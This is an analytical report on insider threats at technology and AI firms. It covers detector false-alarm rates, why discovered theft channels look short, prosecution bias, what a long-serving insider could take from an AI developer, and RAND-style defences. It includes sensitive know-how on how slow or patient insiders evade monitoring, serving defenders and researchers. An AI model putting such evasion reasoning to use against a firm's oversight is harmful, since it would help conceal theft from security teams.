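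That percentage looks good because more than a quarter of the 252 employees were insiders. Over the 501 days, the method also flagged about 42 of the 182 honest employees, or 23%. At the same rates, in a firm with five insiders among 50,000 employees, it would catch four of the insiders and flag about 11,500 honest employees.

Requiring more evidence also takes time. In a separate simulation by Kausar and colleagues, this requirement cut false alarms from about 49 per run to fewer than one, but the average time to confirm an insider more than tripled, and the share of insiders caught fell from 100% to 84%.

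A stricter rule for accusing people does not always protect honest staff. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models decoys, which are files or systems planted to attract insiders. A firm that requires more visits to decoys before it accuses anyone has to plant more decoys or wait longer to catch the same share of insiders. In the paper's main example, the extra decoys caused more false accusations than the stricter rule prevented.

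### Slow theft and sudden theft

Slow theft might be harder to detect, because the thief does less on any given day. Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, tested this possibility on the CERT version 5.2 dataset, which contains 99 insiders of four kinds.

| Invented attack | Insiders | Median length |
|---|---|---|
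| Copying to removable drives and a leak site | 29 | 6 days |
| Theft by an employee looking for another job | 30 | 55 days |
| Sabotage with software that records keystrokes | 10 | 1.4 days |
| Searching with someone else's access and emailing files out | 30 | 75 days |

Their program learned what ordinary activity looked like, then rated periods of a day or more by how unusual they were. They judged it mainly by precision and recall, meaning the share of its alarms that were correct as it caught more of the attacks. A perfect detector scores 1. With one-day periods, the program scored 0.75 on the two short kinds of attack and 0.83 on the two long ones. When the researchers added a little ordinary activity from other employees, the score for short attacks dropped to 0.57, while the score for long ones barely changed.

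The long attacks were not necessarily easier to spot, though. This measure rises when attacks make up more of the test, and a 75-day attack fills many more of the tested periods than a two-day one. The chance that the program ranks a random attack period above a random normal one does not have that problem, and it was slightly higher for short attacks, at 84% against 81% for long ones. This suggests that a single day of a long attack was about as hard to spot as a single day of a short one, but that the long attack offered more days on which to spot it.

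Two features of the test also made detection easier than it would be at a real firm. The researchers trained the program on the insiders' own normal behaviour before and after the attacks, which requires knowing who the insiders are. They chose how to weigh the evidence by checking what worked best on the test data.

A long attack can also involve frequent activity. The insiders in the long CERT scenarios behave unusually for weeks on end, whereas Peter Williams at Trenchant took something only every few months.

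*A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025) models this kind of slowness. The thief has a fixed amount of data to take and chooses how many periods to spread it over, so a longer theft means smaller transfers. A firm that sets its alarm for small transfers stops nearly all the theft, but it must inspect so many innocent transfers that the inspections can cost more than they save.

A firm can also miss a theft spread over several days if it reviews each day separately. Flynt built a scenario in which an insider copies files on one day, compresses them the next and moves the archive to a cloud folder the day after. Each step could be ordinary work, and someone reviewing a single day never sees all three. Keeping a longer history helps, but the reviewer then has more innocent activity to explain.

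### What invented insiders cannot show

Testing a detector on synthetic data can at best confirm that it finds threats matching the data producers' models of behaviour. Glasser and Lindauer, who made the dataset, acknowledge this in *Bridging the Gap*, using removable drives as an example. Synthetic logs can be used to test whether a program finds the heaviest 0.1% of users of these drives, but not whether those users are more likely to be thieves.

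Detectors also tend to score lower when the simulated data is more detailed. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate the staff of three 20-person organisations for a month, including meetings, emails and 15 kinds of attack. Existing detectors had an average F1 of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on the new logs. Those logs are still simulated, so nobody knows how much further the score would fall at a real company.

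The greatest limitation for studying long channels is how little time the data covers. The longest attack in CERT version 5.2 runs for about 160 days, and the whole dataset covers less than a year and a half, so it can't include a case as long as Williams's three years. It also can't test how well a detector performs when an insider's theft has gone on so long that the software treats it as normal behaviour.

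*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* acknowledges that a patient insider could stay within the range of ordinary activity, but says documented insiders don't seem to behave that way. The researchers made their simulated insiders impatient, and detection came 1.7 to 4.5 days later when they removed the impatience. The argument from documented cases is weak, however, because it relies on insiders who were caught. Patient insiders may be missing from the record because their patience helped them avoid detection.

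In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted fictional insiders into records of real people's activity. The false-alarm rate is more believable because the honest behaviour is real, but the thefts are still scripted.

### From alarms to discoveries

Most firms can't properly examine every alarm that their software raises. Suppose a firm has 50,000 employees, 5 of whom are running channels. Each month its software flags half of the insiders and 0.5% of everyone else:

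- False alarms: 49,995 × 0.005 ≈ 250
- True alarms: 5 × 0.5 = 2.5

About 1% of the alarms are correct. If the security team can examine 50 alarms a month and picks them at random, it reaches about a fifth of them. An insider therefore has about a 10% chance of being found in a given month (0.5 × 50/252.5), assuming the team recognises every insider whose alarm it examines.

At a detection rate of 10% a month, discovering an insider takes about 10 months on average. About half of insiders are still undiscovered after six months, and about 8% after two years. Roughly 13% would last longer than the 587 days that Google took to discover Ding's uploads, so a delay that long can occur without an unusual failure by the company or unusual skill by the insider. If false alarms are spread randomly among employees, the software each year flags about 2,900 honest employees at least once.

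The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance of discovery per month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 months |
| Software flags 90% of insiders | 18% | 6 months |
| Team examines 100 alarms | 20% | 5 months |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 48% | 2 months |
| False-alarm rate rises to 1.54% | 3% | 31 months |
| Software flags only 10% of insiders | 2% | 50 months |

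Cutting false alarms helps more than catching more insiders, because the team can then examine nearly every alarm. The 1.54% comes from the test on CERT's hard version, and treating it as a monthly rate is only approximate. Kausar and colleagues' method had a much higher rate, with six false alarms a day for 252 people, which would mean about 1,200 a day at a firm of 50,000.

Random choice is a pessimistic assumption, since a sensible team starts with the most suspicious alarms. If the true alarms always ranked in the top 50, the average wait would fall to two months. The same would happen if a language model could examine all 252 alarms as well as a person. When Flynt tested ten models on a small set of invented logs, several identified the insiders equally well, but their false-alarm rates differed by a factor of about a hundred. A firm would need to choose its model carefully, because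 a poor choice could give the team more false alarms to check.

Other assumptions overstate how well monitoring works. The calculation assumes that examining an insider means recognising one, but Google's investigator questioned Ding and closed the case. It also gives every insider a new 50% chance of being flagged each month. If the software instead flags the same half of insiders every month and never flags the rest, it finds the first group in about five months on average and never finds the others. The firm would see quick discoveries and might conclude that its monitoring was excellent.

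Tips, by contrast, shorten the wait because they add another route to discovery. In the fraud examiners' survey, they exposed far more frauds than software did. So the 10-month figure illustrates how the numbers interact and is not an estimate for any real firm.

### Why discovered channels look short

A collection of known cases leaves out undiscovered channels, a problem called right truncation. To see how much this can distort the collection, suppose that channels start at a steady rate over five years, end only when someone discovers them, and last five years on average. Suppose also that the chance of discovery stays the same however long a channel has been running, so that the lengths follow an exponential distribution.

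At the end of the five years, a researcher who collects every discovered case has only about 37% of the channels, because the other 63% are still running. The discovered channels lasted 1.4 years on average, which is less than a third of the true average, even though the researcher recorded every case correctly.

This happens because a long channel has to start early to end in time. A six-month channel can start at any point in the first four and a half years and still end within the five. A channel of four and a half years has to start in the first six months, so it is nine times less likely to enter the collection. In general, if f(t) gives the relative frequency of channels of length t, and W is the number of years observed, then:

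Relative frequency of length t among discovered cases = f(t) × (W − t), for t between 0 and W

Dividing by the total turns these frequencies into shares. For exponential lengths with a true average of m years, the share of channels discovered within the period is:

Share discovered = 1 − (1 − e^(−W/m)) ÷ (W/m)

When W and m are both five, this comes to 1/e, or about 37%. The results for other averages show how little the discovered cases reveal:

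| True average length | Discovered within five years | Average length of discovered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 0.8 years |
| 2 years | 63% | 1.1 years |
| 5 years | 37% | 1.4 years |
| 10 years | 21% | 1.5 years |

When the true average doubles from five years to ten, the observed average rises by little more than a month. Under these assumptions, the observed average can't exceed about 1.7 years, a third of the period observed, however long the channels last. With 50 discovered cases, chance would move the observed average by about two months in either direction, so a researcher could not tell a true average of five years from one of ten. The share of channels discovered would distinguish the two, but calculating it requires the number of undiscovered channels.

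Observing for longer brings the measured average duration closer to the true one. If the true average is five years, cases collected over ten years average 2.4 years, and cases collected over twenty average 3.5. This is one reason to trust Herbig's study of American spies, which covers almost seven decades, more than a handful of recent technology cases.

#### When some insiders are better at it than others

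The chance of discovery is unlikely to be the same for every insider, although assuming so simplifies the mathematics. Suppose half of insiders are careless and last one year on average, while the other half are careful and last ten. The true average is then 5.5 years, but the cases discovered in a five-year collection average only 0.9 years, and 79% of them involve careless insiders. Careful insiders account for 80% of the channels still running.

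The channels here last slightly longer on average than in the example where everyone faced the same odds, but they look considerably shorter. The firm would also learn mostly about carelessness from studying discovered cases. It might buy software to detect large, hurried transfers and get even better at finding the kind of insider it already found.

The risk of discovery could also grow with time, if each delivery increases the chance that a colleague notices something or if the recipient eventually launches a suspicious product. Few channels would then last ten years, and the true average duration would be closer to what the court cases suggest. The available evidence can't show which effect is stronger in technology firms.

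### Insiders who leave before anyone notices

Many channels probably end because the insider changes jobs, loses access, retires or decides to stop. Suppose that discovery ends channels at a rate of 0.2 a year and these other causes end them at a rate of 0.3 a year. The combined rate is 0.5 a year, so channels last 1 ÷ 0.5, or two years, on average. Discovery ends 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%, of them, and the other 60% end undiscovered.

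| Yearly rate of discovery | Yearly rate of leaving | Average length | Ended by discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 5 years | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 years | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 year | 20% |
| 1.25 | 0.3 | About 8 months | 81% |

The detection rate in the last row is roughly that of the firm with 50,000 employees, where a 10% chance of detection each month corresponds to a yearly rate of about 1.25. Monitoring would end most channels in that firm, but at a detection rate of 0.2 a year, departures would end more channels than monitoring would.

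In the two-year example, the channels that end in discovery also last two years on average. If nobody left the firm, discovery would take five years on average. The average is only two because departures end most of the channels that the firm would have found late. Short channels can therefore be a sign of high staff turnover rather than good security.

Truncation makes the discovered cases look even shorter. After five years of observation, the firm would have discovered only about 25% of the channels that had started, and those would have lasted 1.1 years on average.

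This calculation assumes that a firm never discovers an insider who has left, which is too pessimistic for a firm that reviews departing employees. If these reviews exposed half of the insiders who left, the share of channels eventually discovered would rise from 40% to 70%. The channels would not be any shorter, because the insider has already left by the time of the review.

### What a one-day audit would find

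An audit of everyone working at the firm on one day would have the opposite bias. A channel that lasts four years is running on four times as many days as one that lasts a single year, so an audit is four times as likely to catch it. If channels have been starting at a steady rate for decades, the average full length of those running on the audit day is:

Average length + (variance of lengths ÷ average length)

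If channel lengths follow an exponential distribution, the average length of the channels the audit found is exactly twice the true average. For example, if channels last two years on average, those the audit found would average four years, counting the time they would have run had they not been found. If every channel lasted exactly two years, the average among those found would also be two years, because lengths would not vary.

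An auditor can't wait for each channel to end, so the audit measures only how long each has been running so far. If channel lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of two years, the average time measured this way is also two years. If every channel lasts exactly two years, the average is one year, because the audit catches channels halfway through on average. An auditor who finds several channels that have been running for about two years therefore needs to know how much channel lengths vary before concluding anything about how long a typical one lasts.

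East Germany's collapse resembled an audit of this kind, because it cut off every source who was still active in 1989. Long-serving people make up a larger share of those sources than of everyone the service ever used. Court cases, which accumulate as channels are discovered, include too few long-serving people. The typical length of a channel probably lies between what the two kinds of evidence suggest, but simply averaging them would be unsafe because the Stasi differed from a modern competitor.

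### Which discoveries reach a court

A firm that discovers a channel may tell no one. A prosecution can worry customers, embarrass managers and draw attention to the secrets the firm wants to protect. Dismissing the employee or settling privately is quicker, so there are few criminal cases. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* reviewed about 124 prosecutions under the 1996 law that created the two federal trade secret crimes.

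Some guessed percentages illustrate how few channels may reach court. If firms discover 25 of 100 channels within five years, as in the example with departures, and report one in four of those, and prosecutors charge half of the reported cases, about three reach court. Only someone who already knew all three percentages could recover the total by multiplying the number of court cases by about 33.

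Reporting can also make channels look longer, because firms tend to report large losses, and long channels usually cause more loss and leave more evidence. In the example where discovered cases averaged 1.4 years, if the chance of prosecution rose in proportion to a channel's length, prosecuted cases would average about 2.25 years. That is still less than half the true average of five years, so reporting bias offsets only part of the truncation bias in this example.

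#### Who gets charged

Investigators also choose where to look, and critics say they have focused too much on people of Chinese descent. In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, the lawyer Andrew Kim (2017) examined a random sample of 136 cases under the 1996 law, with 187 defendants charged between 1997 and 2015. Most of those charged from 2009 onwards were of Asian heritage. The Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, published the study.

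Kim extended the research in 2021. According to MIT Technology Review, the number of cases fell from 105 under President Obama to 52 between 2016 and 2020, and more than half of the later defendants had Chinese names. Technology was the most common industry, with 23% of the cases, while only 3% involved university workers. Gorski and Toomey supported Kim's conclusions in *Commentary on Andrew Kim's White Paper* (2021) and noted that the study leaves out the many charges brought under other laws.

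A group's share of defendants can't prove bias by itself, because it depends both on who steals and on whom investigators pursue. Case outcomes are more informative, because if prosecutors accept weaker evidence against one group, more of those cases should fail. Fang and Li (2021), in *Red Scare?*, used statistics to look for prejudice in these prosecutions. SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a research summary from Stanford University, reports that defendants of Chinese heritage faced more counts on average but were more likely to have their cases end in dismissal or acquittal.

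Prosecutors setting a lower bar would produce that pattern, but so could evidence located abroad or more ambitious charges that are harder to prove. The summary also reports that convicted defendants with Chinese names received harsher sentences than those with Western names. This could also reflect prejudice, or judges may have treated thefts for a foreign buyer as more serious.

Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, argues that Kim's study has serious flaws and that the important variable is nationality, not ethnicity. The distinction is a fair criticism of statistics based on names, since a name doesn't reveal citizenship. But it doesn't answer whether investigators treat similar evidence differently, and neither nationality nor ethnicity is evidence that a particular engineer has stolen anything. Lewis (2021), in *What We Know—and Know We Don’t Know—About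 Economic Espionage and Being ‘Chinese’*, emphasises how much is unknown about the scale of the threat.

In February 2022 Matthew Olsen, then head of the US Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative, a programme begun in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. He said a review had found no decision based on bias, but accepted that grouping cases under that name had contributed to a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

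The same concern came up in the Ding case. At a hearing on 8 April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, Law360 reported. The remark was not a ruling, and at the same hearing he indicated he would probably let the espionage charges proceed. In June 2026 he rejected a claim by Ding's lawyers that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

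Unequal attention would distort the record even if every conviction were correct. If two groups of 10,000 engineers each include 10 thieves, and investigators catch four in the group they watch closely and one in the other, the watched group will look four times as dishonest in court records. Its channels will also look shorter because closer attention ends them sooner, while insiders who supply a domestic competitor may carry on unnoticed. Counts of prosecutions therefore can't show which countries or companies run the most sources, and the lengths of prosecuted channels partly depend on where investigators looked.

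## What a long-serving insider could supply from an AI developer

Some insiders may go undiscovered for years, but the extra years matter only if the firm keeps producing something worth taking. At an AI developer, long service matters more for taking training methods than for taking a model's weights. One copy of the weights is complete, so a second adds nothing until the developer trains a better model. Training methods change every few months, so a recipient who wants to keep up needs somebody who still works there.

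| Secret | What makes it stale | What a second year of access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The next model | Nothing until then, and afterwards a newer model |
| Training code and methods | Better methods, or publication | A lot |
| Experimental results, including failures | Changes in how the firm builds models | A lot, because new results keep arriving |
| Chip and data centre designs | The next generation, often years later | Usually little |
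| Business and research plans | The launch or decision they describe | A lot, though each item is soon worthless |
| Security arrangements | Any change the firm makes to them | A lot, mainly by protecting the insider |

The last column is a judgement about how recipients would use each kind of secret, as nobody has measured it.

### Weights: one large copy

Weights are the only item in the table that is useful immediately. A recipient can use and adapt them without doing any research, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND. The weights also reveal some of the techniques behind the model, but not what the developer tried and abandoned.

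Models are hard to steal repeatedly because they are so large. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about fifty times as much as the folder Xiaolang Zhang moved to his wife's laptop. An insider who wanted every new model would have to transfer that much data each time without the firm noticing.

How quickly stolen weights lose their value also depends on who has them. A year-old model is an outdated product for a competitor, but a group that wants a powerful model without its safeguards may need only a single theft, because the old model can still do everything it could when it was stolen.

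### Methods and results: the case for staying

Algorithmic progress (better ways of designing and training models) has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan is a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that more efficient training lets a model reach a higher level with the same or less computing power, as reported in 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

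If methods matter more, an employee who knows the current ones is also more valuable. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. RAND's researchers use an older estimate of about threefold a year, based on language models from 2012 to 2023.

Suppose a recipient steals a developer's methods, catches up, and then learns nothing more. If the developer's methods become six times as efficient each year, the recipient needs six times as much computing power as the developer to train an equally good model after one year, and 36 times as much after two. At the older rate of threefold a year, it needs nine times as much after two years. If a serving insider sends an update every three months, the recipient never needs more than about 1.6 times as much, even at the faster rate.

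Anthropic's caution suggests that it considers this knowledge valuable. In the autumn of 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies tend to be overcautious about secrets, but if the evidence behind one outside assessment could help a rival, a researcher who sees such evidence every week could help it far more.

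Failed experiments are worth stealing too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes progress in AI software as a matter of trying ideas and seeing which ones work, which takes both researchers and computing. The essay uses this model:

Progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. Suppose a stolen record of failures lets the recipient skip half of its planned experiments. It then has twice as much labour and computing for each of the rest and could progress up to twice as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because an idea that fails in one firm's models may work in another's. The record also stops helping once the recipient reaches questions that the developer had not tested before the theft, so the recipient would then need a newer record.

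#### What the recipient needs

A recipient can't use a training method without computing power, data and capable engineers. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some methods also work much better in large training runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a hypothetical technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A small start-up might test such a technique, see almost no benefit and discard it.

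A well-funded company may need less computing power to use an insider's information than people once assumed. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including the later training stages. Another user replied that the most powerful models may have needed more. Even so, the figures suggest that a recipient could use many of the best methods without the world's largest data centres. The Stasi's deliveries helped least in the East German industries that were furthest behind. An AI company close to the leaders would likewise gain more from an insider than one that had barely started.

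### Designs, plans and security arrangements

Chip designs and data centre layouts age slowly because they take years to develop and build. An engineer who copies a finished design has supplied most of its value, as Linwei Ding could have done with Google's chip documents. A second year of access helps mainly if the design was unfinished when first copied, or if the recipient needs help using it. The Russian broker that bought from Peter Williams paid for that kind of support.

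A rival that learns in February of a product launch in March can bring its own launch forward, but by April the information is useless. An insider who stays can report the next launch and the one after that. Research plans stay useful longer because they show which ideas a leading developer thinks are worth its computing time.

Information about security goes out of date whenever the firm changes its systems. The recipient uses it mainly to keep the insider's other material coming. An insider who still works at the firm can describe the changes or warn that an investigation has started, as prosecutors say Gu Gen did at Safran.

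### What rivals can learn lawfully

Much of this knowledge spreads without theft. Researchers publish papers, engineers change jobs, and some companies release their models for anyone to download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay uniquely valuable for years. Outsiders can sometimes work out a technique from how a product behaves, and the RAND report gives the example of the idea of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

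Its example of a valuable secret also shows how a secret can lose its value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, would have improved every later model of a company that stole it early. But researchers published the method in 2017, after which nobody needed to steal it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests, despite using roughly a tenth of the computing and budget. The RAND report attributes this partly to better methods and doesn't suggest that DeepSeek stole them. DeepSeek said the final training run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

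Staff moves are harder to classify. An engineer may use general skills and experience in a new job but not the old employer's secrets, and the two can be hard to separate when the engineer has spent three years on one training method. A competitor that hires the engineer gets most of what a channel would have provided up to that day, at much lower legal risk, but nothing the old employer discovers afterwards.

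Lawful learning can be added to the earlier calculation. If the developer improves by a factor of a each year, the recipient improves by a factor of b through its own work and public sources, and t is the number of years since the last delivery, then:

Computing gap = (a ÷ b)^t

The table takes a as six. The fourfold rate in the last column is invented.

| Time since the last delivery | Recipient learns nothing else (b = 1) | Recipient improves fourfold a year (b = 4) |
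|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 6 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 36 times | 2.25 times |

In the last column, a recipient that stole once and then relied on lawful sources needs only 2.25 times the developer's computing after two years. That is still a large extra cost for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so a continuing source would have value, but far less than if the gap were 36-fold. Epoch AI's sixfold figure also includes methods that anyone could read about, so the true advantage of a single firm's secrets is smaller still. Lawful sources probably substitute least well for records of failure and detailed training settings, because companies have little reason to publish either.

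### Insiders in the RAND reports

In 2024, RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the first widely used security framework for AI developers. The report described weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. It identified 38 distinct ways to steal them and five security levels, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The RAND report also advised developers to give fewer people access to weights and to set up programmes against insider threats.

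Each security level corresponds to a class of attacker. The 2026 report on methods keeps the same five classes:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker |
| 3 | Ten | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal group or industrial spies |
| 4 | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | State-backed group |
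| 5 | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top priority of a leading state |

Insiders who act alone belong in class 3. They have less money and expertise than a criminal gang, but their access makes up for it, and the class explicitly includes senior researchers. An employee working for an intelligence service also has that service's resources, so a firm that meets level 3 may be prepared for a disgruntled engineer but not for one working for a state.

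Methods can leak in more ways than weights can. The 2026 report lists 44 routes, including six that matter specifically for methods. Among them are former employees, people who draw out secrets in conversation, and someone reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder. The report also warns that internal AI assistants with broad access to a firm's code could show staff material they have no permission to see. An insider might then learn about another team's work without opening that team's files.

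RAND's researchers based their ratings on a literature search and 20 experts, who took part in a workshop in May 2025 or answered separately. The experts consistently named human intelligence as the most serious threat. This category covers bribery, extortion, placing candidates in jobs and staff who talk too much. The experts considered former employees a feasible route even for class 1 attackers. These are informed opinions about what could happen and do not show how often it does.

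### Which insiders the developers' commitments cover

In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its safety policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections it requires for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

The policy committed the developer to reducing "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from people without access to the systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated" therefore referred more to an insider's access than to their skill. The standard covered sales staff but not the engineers best placed to copy the weights.

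In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also sets out plans for when AI can automate or dramatically speed up research. Under a goal called "eyes on everything", Anthropic would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders.

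The policy's strongest recommendations are for the whole industry. Under these, a developer at the same point should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The case of Williams, who ran the inquiry into his own leak, shows why senior staff should be included. However, Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. They also concentrate on stolen weights and catastrophic misuse, so an engineer who spent years passing training methods to a competitor might do great commercial damage without being the kind of threat they describe.

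OpenAI said in an earlier public statement, in October 2023, that it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights and that it shared those weights only with Microsoft, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It did not specify which insiders the safeguards were meant to stop, so its statement is more open to interpretation than Anthropic's. Anthropic stated what its promise excluded, which may make the promise sound weaker but makes it easier to check.

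### Recent cases at AI and chip firms

Elon Musk's xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that second case, ruling that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

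xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Lin did not allow another attempt. She found that it still gave no plausible account of OpenAI knowingly obtaining or using confidential information from former xAI staff, as described in Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

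The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle xAI's separate suit against Li, which has no reported outcome. Even if xAI proves all its allegations against him, the case would be theft by a departing employee, like most of the Apple cases.

In 2026 US prosecutors also charged three engineers over processor secrets from Google and other firms. The charges are allegations and concern chips, not AI models.

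No public case shows an insider repeatedly delivering model weights to an outsider, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Few people have had access to the most valuable weights, and only for a few years, so there has been little time for a long-running channel to develop and be discovered. A firm might also deal with a theft privately, and a single theft would not count as a channel, however serious the loss.

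Williams's sales may be the closest parallel to an insider supplying model weights. Like a set of weights, each exploit was a finished product the buyer could use immediately, and the sales continued because Trenchant kept making new exploits. An insider at an AI developer that releases several models a year has similar reasons to stay.

### Defences and what they cost

Developers protect model weights partly by making them hard to move. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said that access to weights required authorisation from two people and that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding them. If such a limit let out 10 gigabytes an hour, a two-terabyte file would take more than eight days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit would not stop an insider from sending out a two-page description of a training method,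 because the file would be so small.

To protect methods, RAND's researchers mainly recommend dividing up knowledge so that no employee has all of it. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 formalises this with compartments and lists of authorised people, and adds data loss prevention and software that looks for unusual behaviour. Level 4 requires two people for access to the most sensitive methods. It also calls for compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, because a replacement may notice what the usual person has been hiding.

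Dividing access by research area limits the damage an insider can do, even if the firm doesn't find them. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a state's agent inside a level 4 firm should be able to reach only one area of research but would still be hard to detect. A channel could therefore run for years, but it would supply much less.

Barriers between teams slow researchers down and cause them to miss ideas. Someone working on training may need results from the team that builds the chips, and each barrier makes them less likely to think of asking. The RAND report predicts few problems at levels 1 and 2, noticeable ones at level 3, and a fundamentally different way of working above that. At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments, all work on the protected methods would take place at approved sites, and some staff might live there.

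The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost. Most of those from intelligence agencies considered physical measures such as soundproofed rooms essential, while some computer security specialists doubted the need for them. Because methods become outdated quickly, a company could reasonably reserve the strictest rules for the few methods that its rivals are unlikely to discover soon.

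The damage to staff trust is harder to estimate. Under Level 4, staff must report personal relationships, have their social media reviewed and follow strict rules on foreign travel. These measures would most affect employees with family abroad, and automated searches of everyone's work would bring other honest staff under suspicion too.

Insider channels could last longer if employees lose trust in the security team, because firms rely heavily on tips to find insiders. Employees who think the team is watching them for signs of disloyalty may be less willing to tell it what they have seen. The RAND report includes whistleblower protection at level 2, well before the more intrusive measures.
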